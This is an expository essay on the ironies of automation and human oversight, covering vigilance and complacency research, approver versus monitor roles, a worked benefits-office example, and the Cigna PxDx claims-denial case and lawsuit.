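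Hollnagel and Dekker object similarly to training that confines people to prescribed actions, but they accept that people need training that extends what they can do. They point to the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training, and the pilots did not know about the software that forced the nose down. Employers have an incentive to limit both kinds of practice, because training costs money and brings in no revenue. Yet operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of faults.

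Only one of Bainbridge's remedies directly addresses the problem of checking a computer that makes better decisions than its operator. The computer could decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow. An operator who disagrees can then trace its steps back to the point where they differ. This helps if that step rests on something the operator can verify, such as a reading from a broken sensor. But if the two weighed the same facts differently, the operator still can't tell which is right. Bainbridge also accepts that a method a person can follow may not be the most efficient one.

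Bainbridge's most far-reaching suggestion is to let the person keep making the decisions while the computer helps by giving advice, catching slips, improving the displays or taking on some of the work at busy times. Someone who keeps deciding stays in practice and knows the current state of the system, which avoids most of the psychological problem. But the person has to do more than follow advice, because people who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. In one study she cites, performance was worse with the computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Where the computer is the better decider, keeping the human capable in this way means accepting worse decisions.

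A compromise is to divide the task, with the person fully in charge of some parts and the machine of the others. The officer might interview claimants while a program does the arithmetic. This avoids the monitor's predicament only if the program is reliable enough that nobody needs to watch it. Otherwise the officer has to monitor the program as well as conduct interviews, and will probably focus on the interviews.

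Hollnagel and Dekker give a reason to doubt that tasks divide so neatly. They describe a common assumption, which they call the substitution principle, that a new machine will have only the effects its designers intended, as if one part could be swapped for another. The assumption generally holds only when the parts do not interact. The program that misreads payslips does interact with the official's work, because its errors carry over into the official's decision. Hollnagel and Dekker say that Bainbridge did not address the assumption explicitly, although she comes close when she writes that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones.

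It may be safer to divide the work by how serious an error would be. The benefits office could let its system grant simple claims and pass the rest to the officer, so that it never refuses anyone automatically. The officer would have a real job and stay in practice on difficult cases. The office would still pay some claims that it should not, and someone would have to sample the grants to find out how many. The officer might also gradually forget what an ordinary claim looks like after no longer seeing them.

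### Files and text instead of valves

Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, apply her ironies to financial trading and cloud computing as well as aviation. More recently, in the blog series *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen has applied them to office work done with language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Friedrichsen also asks whether this kind of work is too different from the work Bainbridge described for the comparison to hold, and to some extent it is.

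The premises about taking over weaken most when the human is an officer reviewing a claim. The work needs no manual dexterity, and the file will usually be the same in an hour's time, so the officer can come to understand it by reading. The office can easily shut the process down by holding a letter back, though the delay may harm a claimant who needs the money. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but an employer can bring that pressure back by sending more files than the officer can read.

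The premise about attention applies differently to the officer, who has something to do all day, unlike an operator watching a quiet panel. But if 2 percent of the decisions are wrong, the officer will read 49 sound ones for each faulty one, and may come to expect the next to be sound too.

Long-term knowledge matters as much in an office as in a plant, and there is no obvious reason why it should last longer without use. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 120 articles and 62 Reddit discussions about AI by people who design websites and apps. It found concern about losing critical design skills, although most of the writers were pleased to hand over repetitive work. One designer complained that verifying the output cancelled out the time saved, a problem similar to that of the operators who did worse with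 a computer's help. The study is evidence of what designers who post online think, but it did not measure their skills.

People may find it harder to check a machine that makes better decisions than they do when it produces text than when it controls valves. A pressure vessel has a rated limit, but as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a long report or software often has no single correct answer to compare it with. They cite research in which experienced programmers overseeing AI agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Tests are an independent standard, but they can miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

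AI agents also remove some of the time that makes office work easier to check. A file waits until someone reads it, but an agent may be editing records or making payments while its user is still reading about an earlier step. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. Supervising such an agent is more like monitoring a fast-moving plant than reviewing a stack of claims. The user will often press the stop button too late unless the agent has to wait for permission before it acts.

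## How well people monitor and take over

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The crews were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory. He began the experimental research that Bainbridge later used to support her claim about the limits of a human monitor's attention.

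In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the main test. People watched a pointer move around a blank white face one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, about once every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. People missed more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover while they kept watching. Those who took the break did as well afterward as they had at the start.

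Detection fell moderately over the two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, puts the fall at about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the session. Later studies found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. The starting level matters as much as the drop, because even fresh observers missed many signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) compares three early sets of results, in which detection fell from about 85 to 75 percent in one laboratory and from around 70 to just over 50 percent in the other two.

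Mackworth warned some participants that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. A telephone call telling participants to try harder did improve performance, perhaps because it interrupted the task. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance, which makes rest one of the easier remedies available.

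### Missing a signal, or declining to report it

A person can miss a signal because they can't tell it from everything else on the screen, or because they notice something odd but decide it isn't odd enough to report. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. If someone gets worse at telling signals from everything else (lower sensitivity), they detect fewer signals for any given number of false alarms. If they only demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal (a stricter criterion), detections and false alarms fall together.

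Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people report fewer signals during a long watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report, with no loss of sensitivity, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers sometimes just stop looking, which also reduces both correct detections and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other explanations in the data. *The vigilance decrement* leaves the dispute open but notes that the evidence for a loss of sensitivity has recently been challenged.

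One experiment comes close to the hypothetical benefits office, where 2 percent of decisions are wrong. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. This happened on 2 to 36 percent of trials, depending on the group. When targets were rarer, people reported fewer of them and raised fewer false alarms. Correct reports and false alarms both tended to fall over time, but sensitivity did not. People who rarely saw a target seem to have become less inclined to believe they had seen one.

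Unlike someone watching disks, an officer reading claims sets the pace, sees a different file each time, and has to think to find an error. Research on complicated tasks does not settle whether these differences help or hurt performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance began to fall from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed a fair number of signals throughout. It would therefore be rash to tell the benefits office that its officer's performance will decline after 20 minutes. The effect of rarity is safer to apply to the officer, because it depends on what people expect rather than on tired eyes.

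### Monitoring with something else to do

Few operators have only one thing to watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested what happens when people monitor automation while doing other work. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the gauges for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

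The automated routine was equally reliable throughout for some participants, while for others it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and a person had ten seconds to respond to each one that the automated routine missed. The routine caught 14 of the 16 at its more reliable setting and nine at its less reliable setting. People whose routine alternated between the settings were soon catching more than 80 percent of what it missed, while those whose routine stayed at one setting remained well below that. The experimenters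 switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with the unvarying routine improved, but they never caught up with the others.

When the machine failed at a constant rate, people who had to catch seven failures in ten minutes did no better than people who had to catch two. So the rarity of failures can't fully explain why people miss them, at least within this range. The researchers thought that people form a settled view of a machine early on and stop revising it unless its behavior gives them a reason to.

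"Complacency" may be a harsh word for this. The experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, though they had also warned them that the routine was not completely reliable. Someone who glanced at the gauges only occasionally was arguably doing as asked. But both groups had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them.

In the 1993 experiments, people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is only weak evidence against Bainbridge's view that nobody could keep up such a watch, because failures came every few minutes and a session lasted half an hour. Automation that missed one malfunction in eight, as in these experiments, would also be too unreliable for an airline to buy. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could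 harm performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99 percent reliable or better, but they did not test this.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, both experts and novices become complacent when using automation, and simple practice does not prevent it.

Driving raises the same problem of divided attention, except that drivers choose their own distractions. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that people who do other things at the wheel know less about what is happening around them when automation is on than when they drive by hand. It also distinguished adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed but still requires the driver to watch the road, from highly automated driving, which lets the driver look away. Studies of partially automated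 systems, which fall between these two, disagreed on whether drivers looked away from the road markedly more often with the system on and whether it changed the mental effort of driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, because of this disagreement.

### Taking over

A monitor who notices a failure still has to take over, with whatever understanding of the situation they have at that moment.

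Endsley, whose work gave the field its standard account of situation awareness, tested people on a navigation task that an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) could perform to varying degrees. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure. Endsley concluded that this was most likely because people had shifted from working things out to passively receiving information. That would explain why a display full of accurate information may not be enough, since an operator can look at every figure without putting them together.

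In his part of the article by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens points out that people remember actions better if they came up with them, which psychologists call the generation effect. A person who chose to open a valve ten minutes ago is more likely to remember that it is open than a person who watched a program open it. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller.

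How well people recover from an automation failure seems to depend on which part of the task the machine was doing. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a changing control task, with the work divided between person and machine in several ways. They recovered less well when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them.

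However, people don't always perform badly when they take over. In another experiment from the 1992 report, 18 young adults in three groups had one of their three flight tasks automated for ten minutes and then took it back, repeating this cycle four times. They didn't pay much attention to the task while it was automated. When the experimenters planted small irregularities in the automation's behaviour, participants reported at most half of them, and only a quarter of those in fuel management. Yet after taking the task back, they performed about as well as a comparison group that had never used the automation.

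There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Each group had only six people, so the study could have missed a modest disadvantage. More importantly, the handover came on schedule and everything was working, so participants did not have to diagnose a fault while also fixing it.

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected, and two pilots who had been monitoring a routine cruise suddenly had to take over and fly by hand at high altitude in the dark. The captain was taking a rest break. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never carried out the recovery,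 which begins with lowering the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Wickens gives the crash as an example of the problems that arise when automation fails and a person must take over. It fits that description, but it can't show which of those problems the crew had. They may have lacked a current picture of the flight, practice at flying by hand at that height, or time to make sense of contradictory instruments. The experiments above can separate these causes, but only by making the rest of the situation much easier.

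### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers call the expected trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. A 2014 meta-analysis tested for this effect in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

The meta-analysis used rankings because the original studies reported their results so differently. A score of +1 means performance improved with each step up in automation, −1 means it worsened with each step, and 0 means there was no consistent change. The average score was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, which nine of the experiments measured. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average score of −0.29, although the results varied considerably between studies.

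The trade-off therefore appeared, but it was weaker on the side of failure, where people coped worse after heavier automation in only five of the nine experiments. Rankings also don't measure the size of an effect, so a score of −0.34 could represent a slight delay or a disaster.

The pattern looked much stronger when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it, where the score for failures was −0.90. This suggests designers could leave people some part in choosing actions even when a machine does the analysis. But the result seems to rest on just two experiments, so the threshold is a promising idea and not yet established.

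In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection, which is that 14 of the 18 experiments tested only students. Of the other four, one tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they see little sign of it in complex professional work.

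In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. A computer system helped the crews run test procedures, with levels of automation ranging from none to high. In some trials a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and their situation awareness was better on the study's measure.

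Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the automation itself stops or gives bad instructions. In the experiment, a valve in the plant stuck while the computer system that helped the crews kept working. A working system would not be expected to make people worse at dealing with a stuck valve. They also thought eight crews in each condition might be too few, and they objected that the measure of awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. They noted that the operators' own ratings did show them feeling further out of the loop as automation increased.

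Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument about the valve. The nuclear experiment is still useful to a plant manager, since many emergencies begin with a broken valve and a working computer, but it doesn't show how well people cope when the computer is wrong. Both sides agree that too few tests have used professionals doing their real work, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for complex systems.

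### Fading skill and AI agents

None of these experiments can show a skill declining, because most participants learned the task on the day and the sessions lasted hours at most. Bainbridge was worried about what happens to people over years.

Concern about this has grown with AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking prolonged use of AI systems to weaker analytical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise abnormalities. They conclude that overseeing AI gradually damages the overseer. Much of this research concerns people who use AI to help with their own work, such as writing essays, so applying it to people whose job is to catch a system's mistakes requires a further inference. The people who rely on AI most may also have differed from others before they started using it. The most convincing study would test the same people without AI, before and after they came to depend on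 it, and compare them with colleagues who had never used it.

Their evidence on programmers is closer to the monitor's job. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan. They became disengaged from the code and had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems in it. That could be a loss of skill, but it sounds at least as much like the passive processing in Endsley's navigation study. The difference matters because someone who has lost track of how one program works can recover by reading it for an afternoon, whereas someone who has forgotten how to program needs retraining.

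Working with a coding agent also resembles the conditions of the 1993 flight simulator study fairly closely. The user has other work to do, and the agent performs steadily and mostly produces acceptable work. If the results carry over, users will check a lot at first and much less once they have formed an opinion of the agent. The developers' shortcuts are consistent with this but don't prove it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate points of friction, and employers to rotate people through the overseer's role before their attention declines. The vigilance studies support rotation reasonably well, but the experiments described here support friction less directly.

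### What an officer's objections are worth

Suppose the officer in the benefits office is a fairly good monitor. The system decides 400 claims a day and gets 8 wrong. The officer looks at all 400, objects to 40 percent of the wrong decisions, and objects to 5 percent of the right ones.

The officer then catches 3.2 errors on an average day and misses 4.8. The officer also objects to 5 percent of the 392 correct decisions, or 19.6 a day. Of about 23 objections a day, 3.2 are right, or 14 percent.

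Now suppose that the supplier improves the system and the error rate falls to 0.2 percent. The officer is as perceptive as before, but there is now less than one error a day to find, and the officer catches an average of 0.32 a day, or about one every three working days. The number of groundless objections barely changes, because the officer still reviews about as many correct decisions, so fewer than 2 percent of the officer's objections are now right.

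| | 2% errors | 0.2% errors | 0.2% errors, stricter officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions a day | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Caught | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Missed | 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Groundless objections | 19.6 | 20 | 4 |
| Share of objections that are right | 14% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

Claimants are much better off with the improved system, since the officer now misses about one error every two days instead of about five a day. But the officer's experience of the job gets worse. In a five-day week they raise about 100 objections, of which perhaps one or two are correct. If a colleague takes ten minutes to look into each objection, the office used to spend a little over an hour for every error it found and now spends more than ten hours.

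An officer who learns how these objections turn out will sensibly begin to doubt them, because a file that looks wrong is probably fine. The natural response is to object only when the case seems overwhelming. The last column shows what this might do, assuming the standard signal-detection model, no change in the officer's ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and an officer strict enough to object to only 1 percent of correct decisions. The office gets far fewer false alarms, but the officer catches about 17 percent of errors instead of 40, or roughly one error every seven working days. About 29 of every 30 objections are still groundless.

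Baddeley and Colquhoun saw the same shift with their disks, and it can happen even when nobody in the office is lazy or bored. The calculation for the improved system is therefore probably too optimistic. It assumes the officer would still catch 40 percent of errors if they became ten times rarer, but the experiments suggest that the rate would fall.

The officer's loss of confidence is partly a mistake, though. The officer objects to 40 percent of wrong decisions and 5 percent of right ones, so an objection multiplies the odds of an error by eight. With the old system, an objection raised the chance of an error from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 7. With the improved system, it raises the chance from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 63. The officer's judgement is as informative as before, but an objection is now a poor reason to reverse a decision. It still narrows the search for errors, because the files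 the officer objects to are about eight times as likely to contain one as the average file.

The officer probably won't see this from the feedback they get. A groundless objection comes back within days, with a note from whoever checked it, but a missed error may surface months later, if a refused claimant appeals. Someone who was paid too much has little reason to complain. The officer therefore hears about nearly every false alarm and hardly any of the misses, and will tend to require stronger grounds for objecting than the figures justify.

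The vigilance research suggests one way to counter this. Feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments, and according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practise with frequent signals do better even when signals become rare. The office could slip files with known errors into the officer's queue and tell the officer the results the same day. If it added eight a day to the improved system's output, about 15 percent of the officer's objections would be right, slightly more than with the old system, and the officer would have a reason to keep objecting. The office would have to remove every planted file before a letter went out.

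## Approving a decision versus being able to stop it

The officer in those calculations was a monitor, as in version A of the benefits office, not an approver, as in version B. Baum and Laux treat the two roles as different in kind, comparing approvers to gates and monitors to switches. They define each role by what happens when the person does nothing.

The formal term for a gate, a person without whom no decision takes effect, is "constitutive". A switch, a person who can change a single decision or stop the whole process, is "corrective". The constitutive category is slightly wider than approvers, because it also includes a clerk who has to type in every claim but doesn't approve any.

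Suppose one officer monitors 400 letters to claimants, which will go out at five o'clock unless the officer stops them. The officer reads every file, finds nothing wrong and lets the letters go. Another officer reads the same files and approves them all. The claimants get identical letters on the same day, but on Baum and Laux's account the approver was a cause of every letter, while the monitor made no causal difference to any of them. They still think the monitor's work was worthwhile, because the monitor would have caught a faulty letter. A monitor who does stop a letter is as necessary to that one outcome as an approver is to all of them.

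On the ten-level scale of automation, level 5 requires a person's approval and level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the scale makes this difference look like one more small step towards machine authority, when the person's causal role has changed completely. A longer veto window doesn't restore the earlier role, because if the officer has a week to stop each letter and does nothing, the letter still goes out.

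The two arrangements also fail differently:

| | Approver (level 5) | Monitor (level 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The person is away | Right and wrong decisions all wait | Right and wrong decisions all take effect |
| The person has too many cases | A queue forms, or the person approves without judging | Decisions take effect unread |
| The person stops paying attention | Wrong decisions take effect with a signature | Wrong decisions take effect without one |

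Whether it is safer to require a person's approval or only give them the power to stop a decision depends on which does more harm, a delay or a mistake. A claimant with no money for food may be worse off waiting for an approver than taking a 2 percent risk of a wrong decision.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Engineers and lawyers often describe these positions in terms of a loop. Baum and Laux propose using "human in the loop" for someone with a constitutive role, such as an approver, and "human on the loop" for someone with a corrective role, such as a monitor.

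Actual usage is much looser. Computer scientists use "in the loop" both for an annotator who repeatedly labels examples selected because a learning system is least certain about them, and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The annotator helps train a model but makes no decisions about job applicants. If the recommendation takes effect by default, the manager is only a monitor.

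The phrase "in the loop" is confusing partly because it arose separately in aviation, weapons and machine learning. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that when Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about operators who perform badly "out of the loop", they mainly meant people who had lost track of information. Billings, writing about aircraft in 1991, described "management by consent", which requires the pilot's involvement and is closer to approval. Baum and Laux say that in the debate over autonomous weapons, the difference between being in and on the loop directly affects whether a use of force is lawful. Machine learning has an actual loop, in which people's feedback improves the model, but its purpose is learning, not oversight.

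Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the image of a loop for systems that make decisions. The image suits a robot, whose sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. Sheridan and colleagues added a person to such a circuit in an early diagram, and that person is literally in a loop. But a decision system takes in information from many places and sends out a result, and nobody routinely expects that result to flow back to each source.

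A thermostat that overheats a room soon registers the heat, but a benefits system that wrongly refuses a claim receives no such signal, and the next day's files look the same as before. Anyone who pictures the system as a loop may still assume that the person in it will learn of mistakes.

In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" can also mean just keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. A company can therefore truthfully say it has a human in the loop whether that person approves every decision, could stop some of them, or only gets a copy. Wilson and colleagues call the reassuring use of such language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

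Their objection is strong against the slogan but weak against Baum and Laux's distinction, which can be stated without mentioning a loop. Decision systems can also have slow feedback, as when a tribunal overturns a refusal and the office changes its rules, but somebody has to set it up. Whatever terms people use, Wilson and colleagues sensibly advise asking whether the human is there while the system learns or while it decides, what effect that person has, and what evidence there is of the effect.

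### Correcting during, after and in advance

A monitor does not have to be watching at the moment of decision. Baum and Laux distinguish three timings.

- Correction during operation (they call it synchronous) comes before the decision takes effect. The officer pulls a letter out of the evening's post.
- Correction afterwards (asynchronous) comes from periodic review, and it changes how the system behaves in future. An auditor samples last week's letters, finds that the program misreads one kind of payslip, and has the program fixed.
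- Correction in advance (anticipatory) means setting limits on what the system may do. A manager forbids it to cut any payment by more than £50 a week.

When the system reaches a wrong decision about a particular claimant, only the officer can stop it before it affects them. The office may reopen the case after the audit, but by then the claimant has received the letter and may have missed a rent payment.

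A correction happens "during" operation if it comes before the decision takes effect and "afterwards" if it comes later, however much time has passed since the decision was made. If the decision letters go out at five o'clock, a reviewer who checks the morning's decisions at four is correcting during operation, while one who checks them at six is correcting afterwards.

Correction in advance is harder to separate from ordinary design, because every design choice limits what a system will do later. Baum and Laux count a limit as correction only if someone sets it for a particular context while the system is in service, and can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. The manager's £50 rule qualifies if the office looks at the results and reconsiders the figure. Sheridan and Hennessy's supervisor does something similar when planning a job and learning from the last one.

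Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to remain workable for AI agents that are too fast and too numerous for anyone to review each action. That seems right, but such a limit only guards against harms that somebody anticipated. The £50 rule, for example, would not help a new claimant whom the system wrongly refuses.

### Awkward cases

A button marked "approve" may only give a person the power to veto. Suppose the office asks its officer to approve each letter, but sends any letter that has waited 48 hours. The officer is then a monitor with 48 hours to stop each letter, since the letters go out if the officer does nothing.

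A reviewer who signs off a batch may be approving the decisions or may only be able to stop them. Baum and Laux describe decisions that an organisation releases only after batch review as monitored during operation, with a delay. They also say that a mandatory sign-off makes the person a gate. These statements are compatible only if the batch would go out without the reviewer's consent. The reviewer is a monitor if the day's letters go out at five unless the reviewer removes some, and an approver if they cannot go out until the reviewer clicks to release them. When the reviewer is an approver, a single click can be a necessary cause of 400 decisions, even though the reviewer may not have judged any of them.

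A person at the controls of a self-driving car can't monitor its emergency braking in any useful sense, because the car detects an obstacle and brakes before anyone inside could react. But someone who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity, perhaps within a legal range, can correct the braking in advance. In Baum and Laux's example, the same car waits for confirmation before it changes lanes, but chooses its own route around traffic unless someone overrides it. On a single journey, one person therefore approves lane changes, monitors the route and sets limits for the brakes.

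Holding several roles can create a conflict. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, imagine a personnel manager who uses an AI system to choose candidates for interview and must also watch it for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite more people who look less suitable on paper, the manager has a reason not to act. Baum and Laux add that someone who helps to run a process knows it well but may become too close to it to criticise it. They suggest showing such people where their judgements differ from an independent benchmark, or giving part of the oversight to someone else.

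A separate person may not be independent either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The system issues alerts on its own, and the clinician can override them. After long use, though, the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions. If the system misses some kind of patient, the clinician may miss them too.

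### Fifty-four seconds a claim

In version B of the benefits office, the officer has six hours to approve 400 claims, which leaves 54 seconds for each. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary silent reading speed, the officer can read about 215 words in that time if they do nothing else, such as opening a payslip or looking up a rule.

The real figure is worse, because some files need longer. If the officer doubts 23 claims a day, as in the earlier calculation, and spends ten minutes on each, those claims take nearly four hours. That leaves about 20 seconds for a first look at each of the 400.

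Reading every file for ten minutes would take eleven officers. With only one, 36 claimants a day get a decision and 364 join the queue. A manager can see the queue, but can't easily see whether the officer is thinking, so the officer will face pressure to approve faster.

As a monitor in version A, the same officer could read 36 files properly and let the other 364 through unread. An officer who picked the 36 at random and spotted every error in them would catch about two errors every three days. If a filter picked out files in which errors were five times as common, the officer would catch between three and four of each day's eight. An approver could concentrate on 36 files only by approving the other 364 unread, which is effectively monitoring with the added work of clicking to approve each unread file.

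### The doctors at Cigna

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, reportedly spent far less than 54 seconds on a claim. In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match on Cigna's list, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, to be rejected as not medically necessary.

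According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

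If that account is right, the doctors approved decisions but judged almost nothing. Cigna had settled most cases earlier, when it drew up the list. In 2014 its staff considered adding to it a test for nerve damage that the company had been paying for without review. They estimated that the change would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. Whoever agreed to that change had more influence over those claims than the doctors who later signed the letters.

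Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of the denials, for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The second refusal suggests that speed was not the only problem, since that doctor had apparently looked at the records and still got it wrong. Corrections were also rare by design, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal.

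Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. Cigna says the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks and that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It adds that the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the bill. Cigna also says its medical directors do review the claims that fail to match.

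That last point is disputed. No doctor had to look at the 94 percent of claims, so the figure doesn't show how carefully doctors looked at the rest. Cigna's best defence might be that the medical judgement was made when a former paediatrician and his team created the list. A good list could be a reasonable safeguard, but then the doctor's signature adds very little, and a patient who thinks it means a doctor considered the case has been misled.

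Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that doctors using the PxDx algorithm met that promise. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that, on the patients' account, a doctor with 1.2 seconds for each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

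The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did. Parts of the ruling favoured Cigna. The company produced evidence that the insurance claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge also dismissed all six patients' legal claims for the denied benefits themselves, with permission to amend them. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the doctors' role would be the same if they had been approving denials from a paper list.

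On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed giving Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the patients until 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

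### What an overseer needs

Neither a signature nor a stop button makes someone an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives none, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections.
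- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. It need not be perfect.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. A person may lack it through exhaustion, or because watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions may have all the power and knowledge required and use them to make the results worse.

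Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so on their view an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

An officer who has 54 seconds per claim has causal power, since no letter leaves without approval, and may badly want to get the decisions right, but doesn't know enough about the cases. More time would help, and so would a filter that picks out the files most worth reading, which Sterz and colleagues list among the design features that support oversight. An on-screen warning to "check carefully" would address the officer's intentions, which are probably already good, rather than the lack of knowledge.

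The conditions are less useful for deciding how much knowledge and control is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave words such as "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions system call for different kinds of both. An office that wants to know whether its officer meets the standard still has to test the officer, for instance with planted errors.

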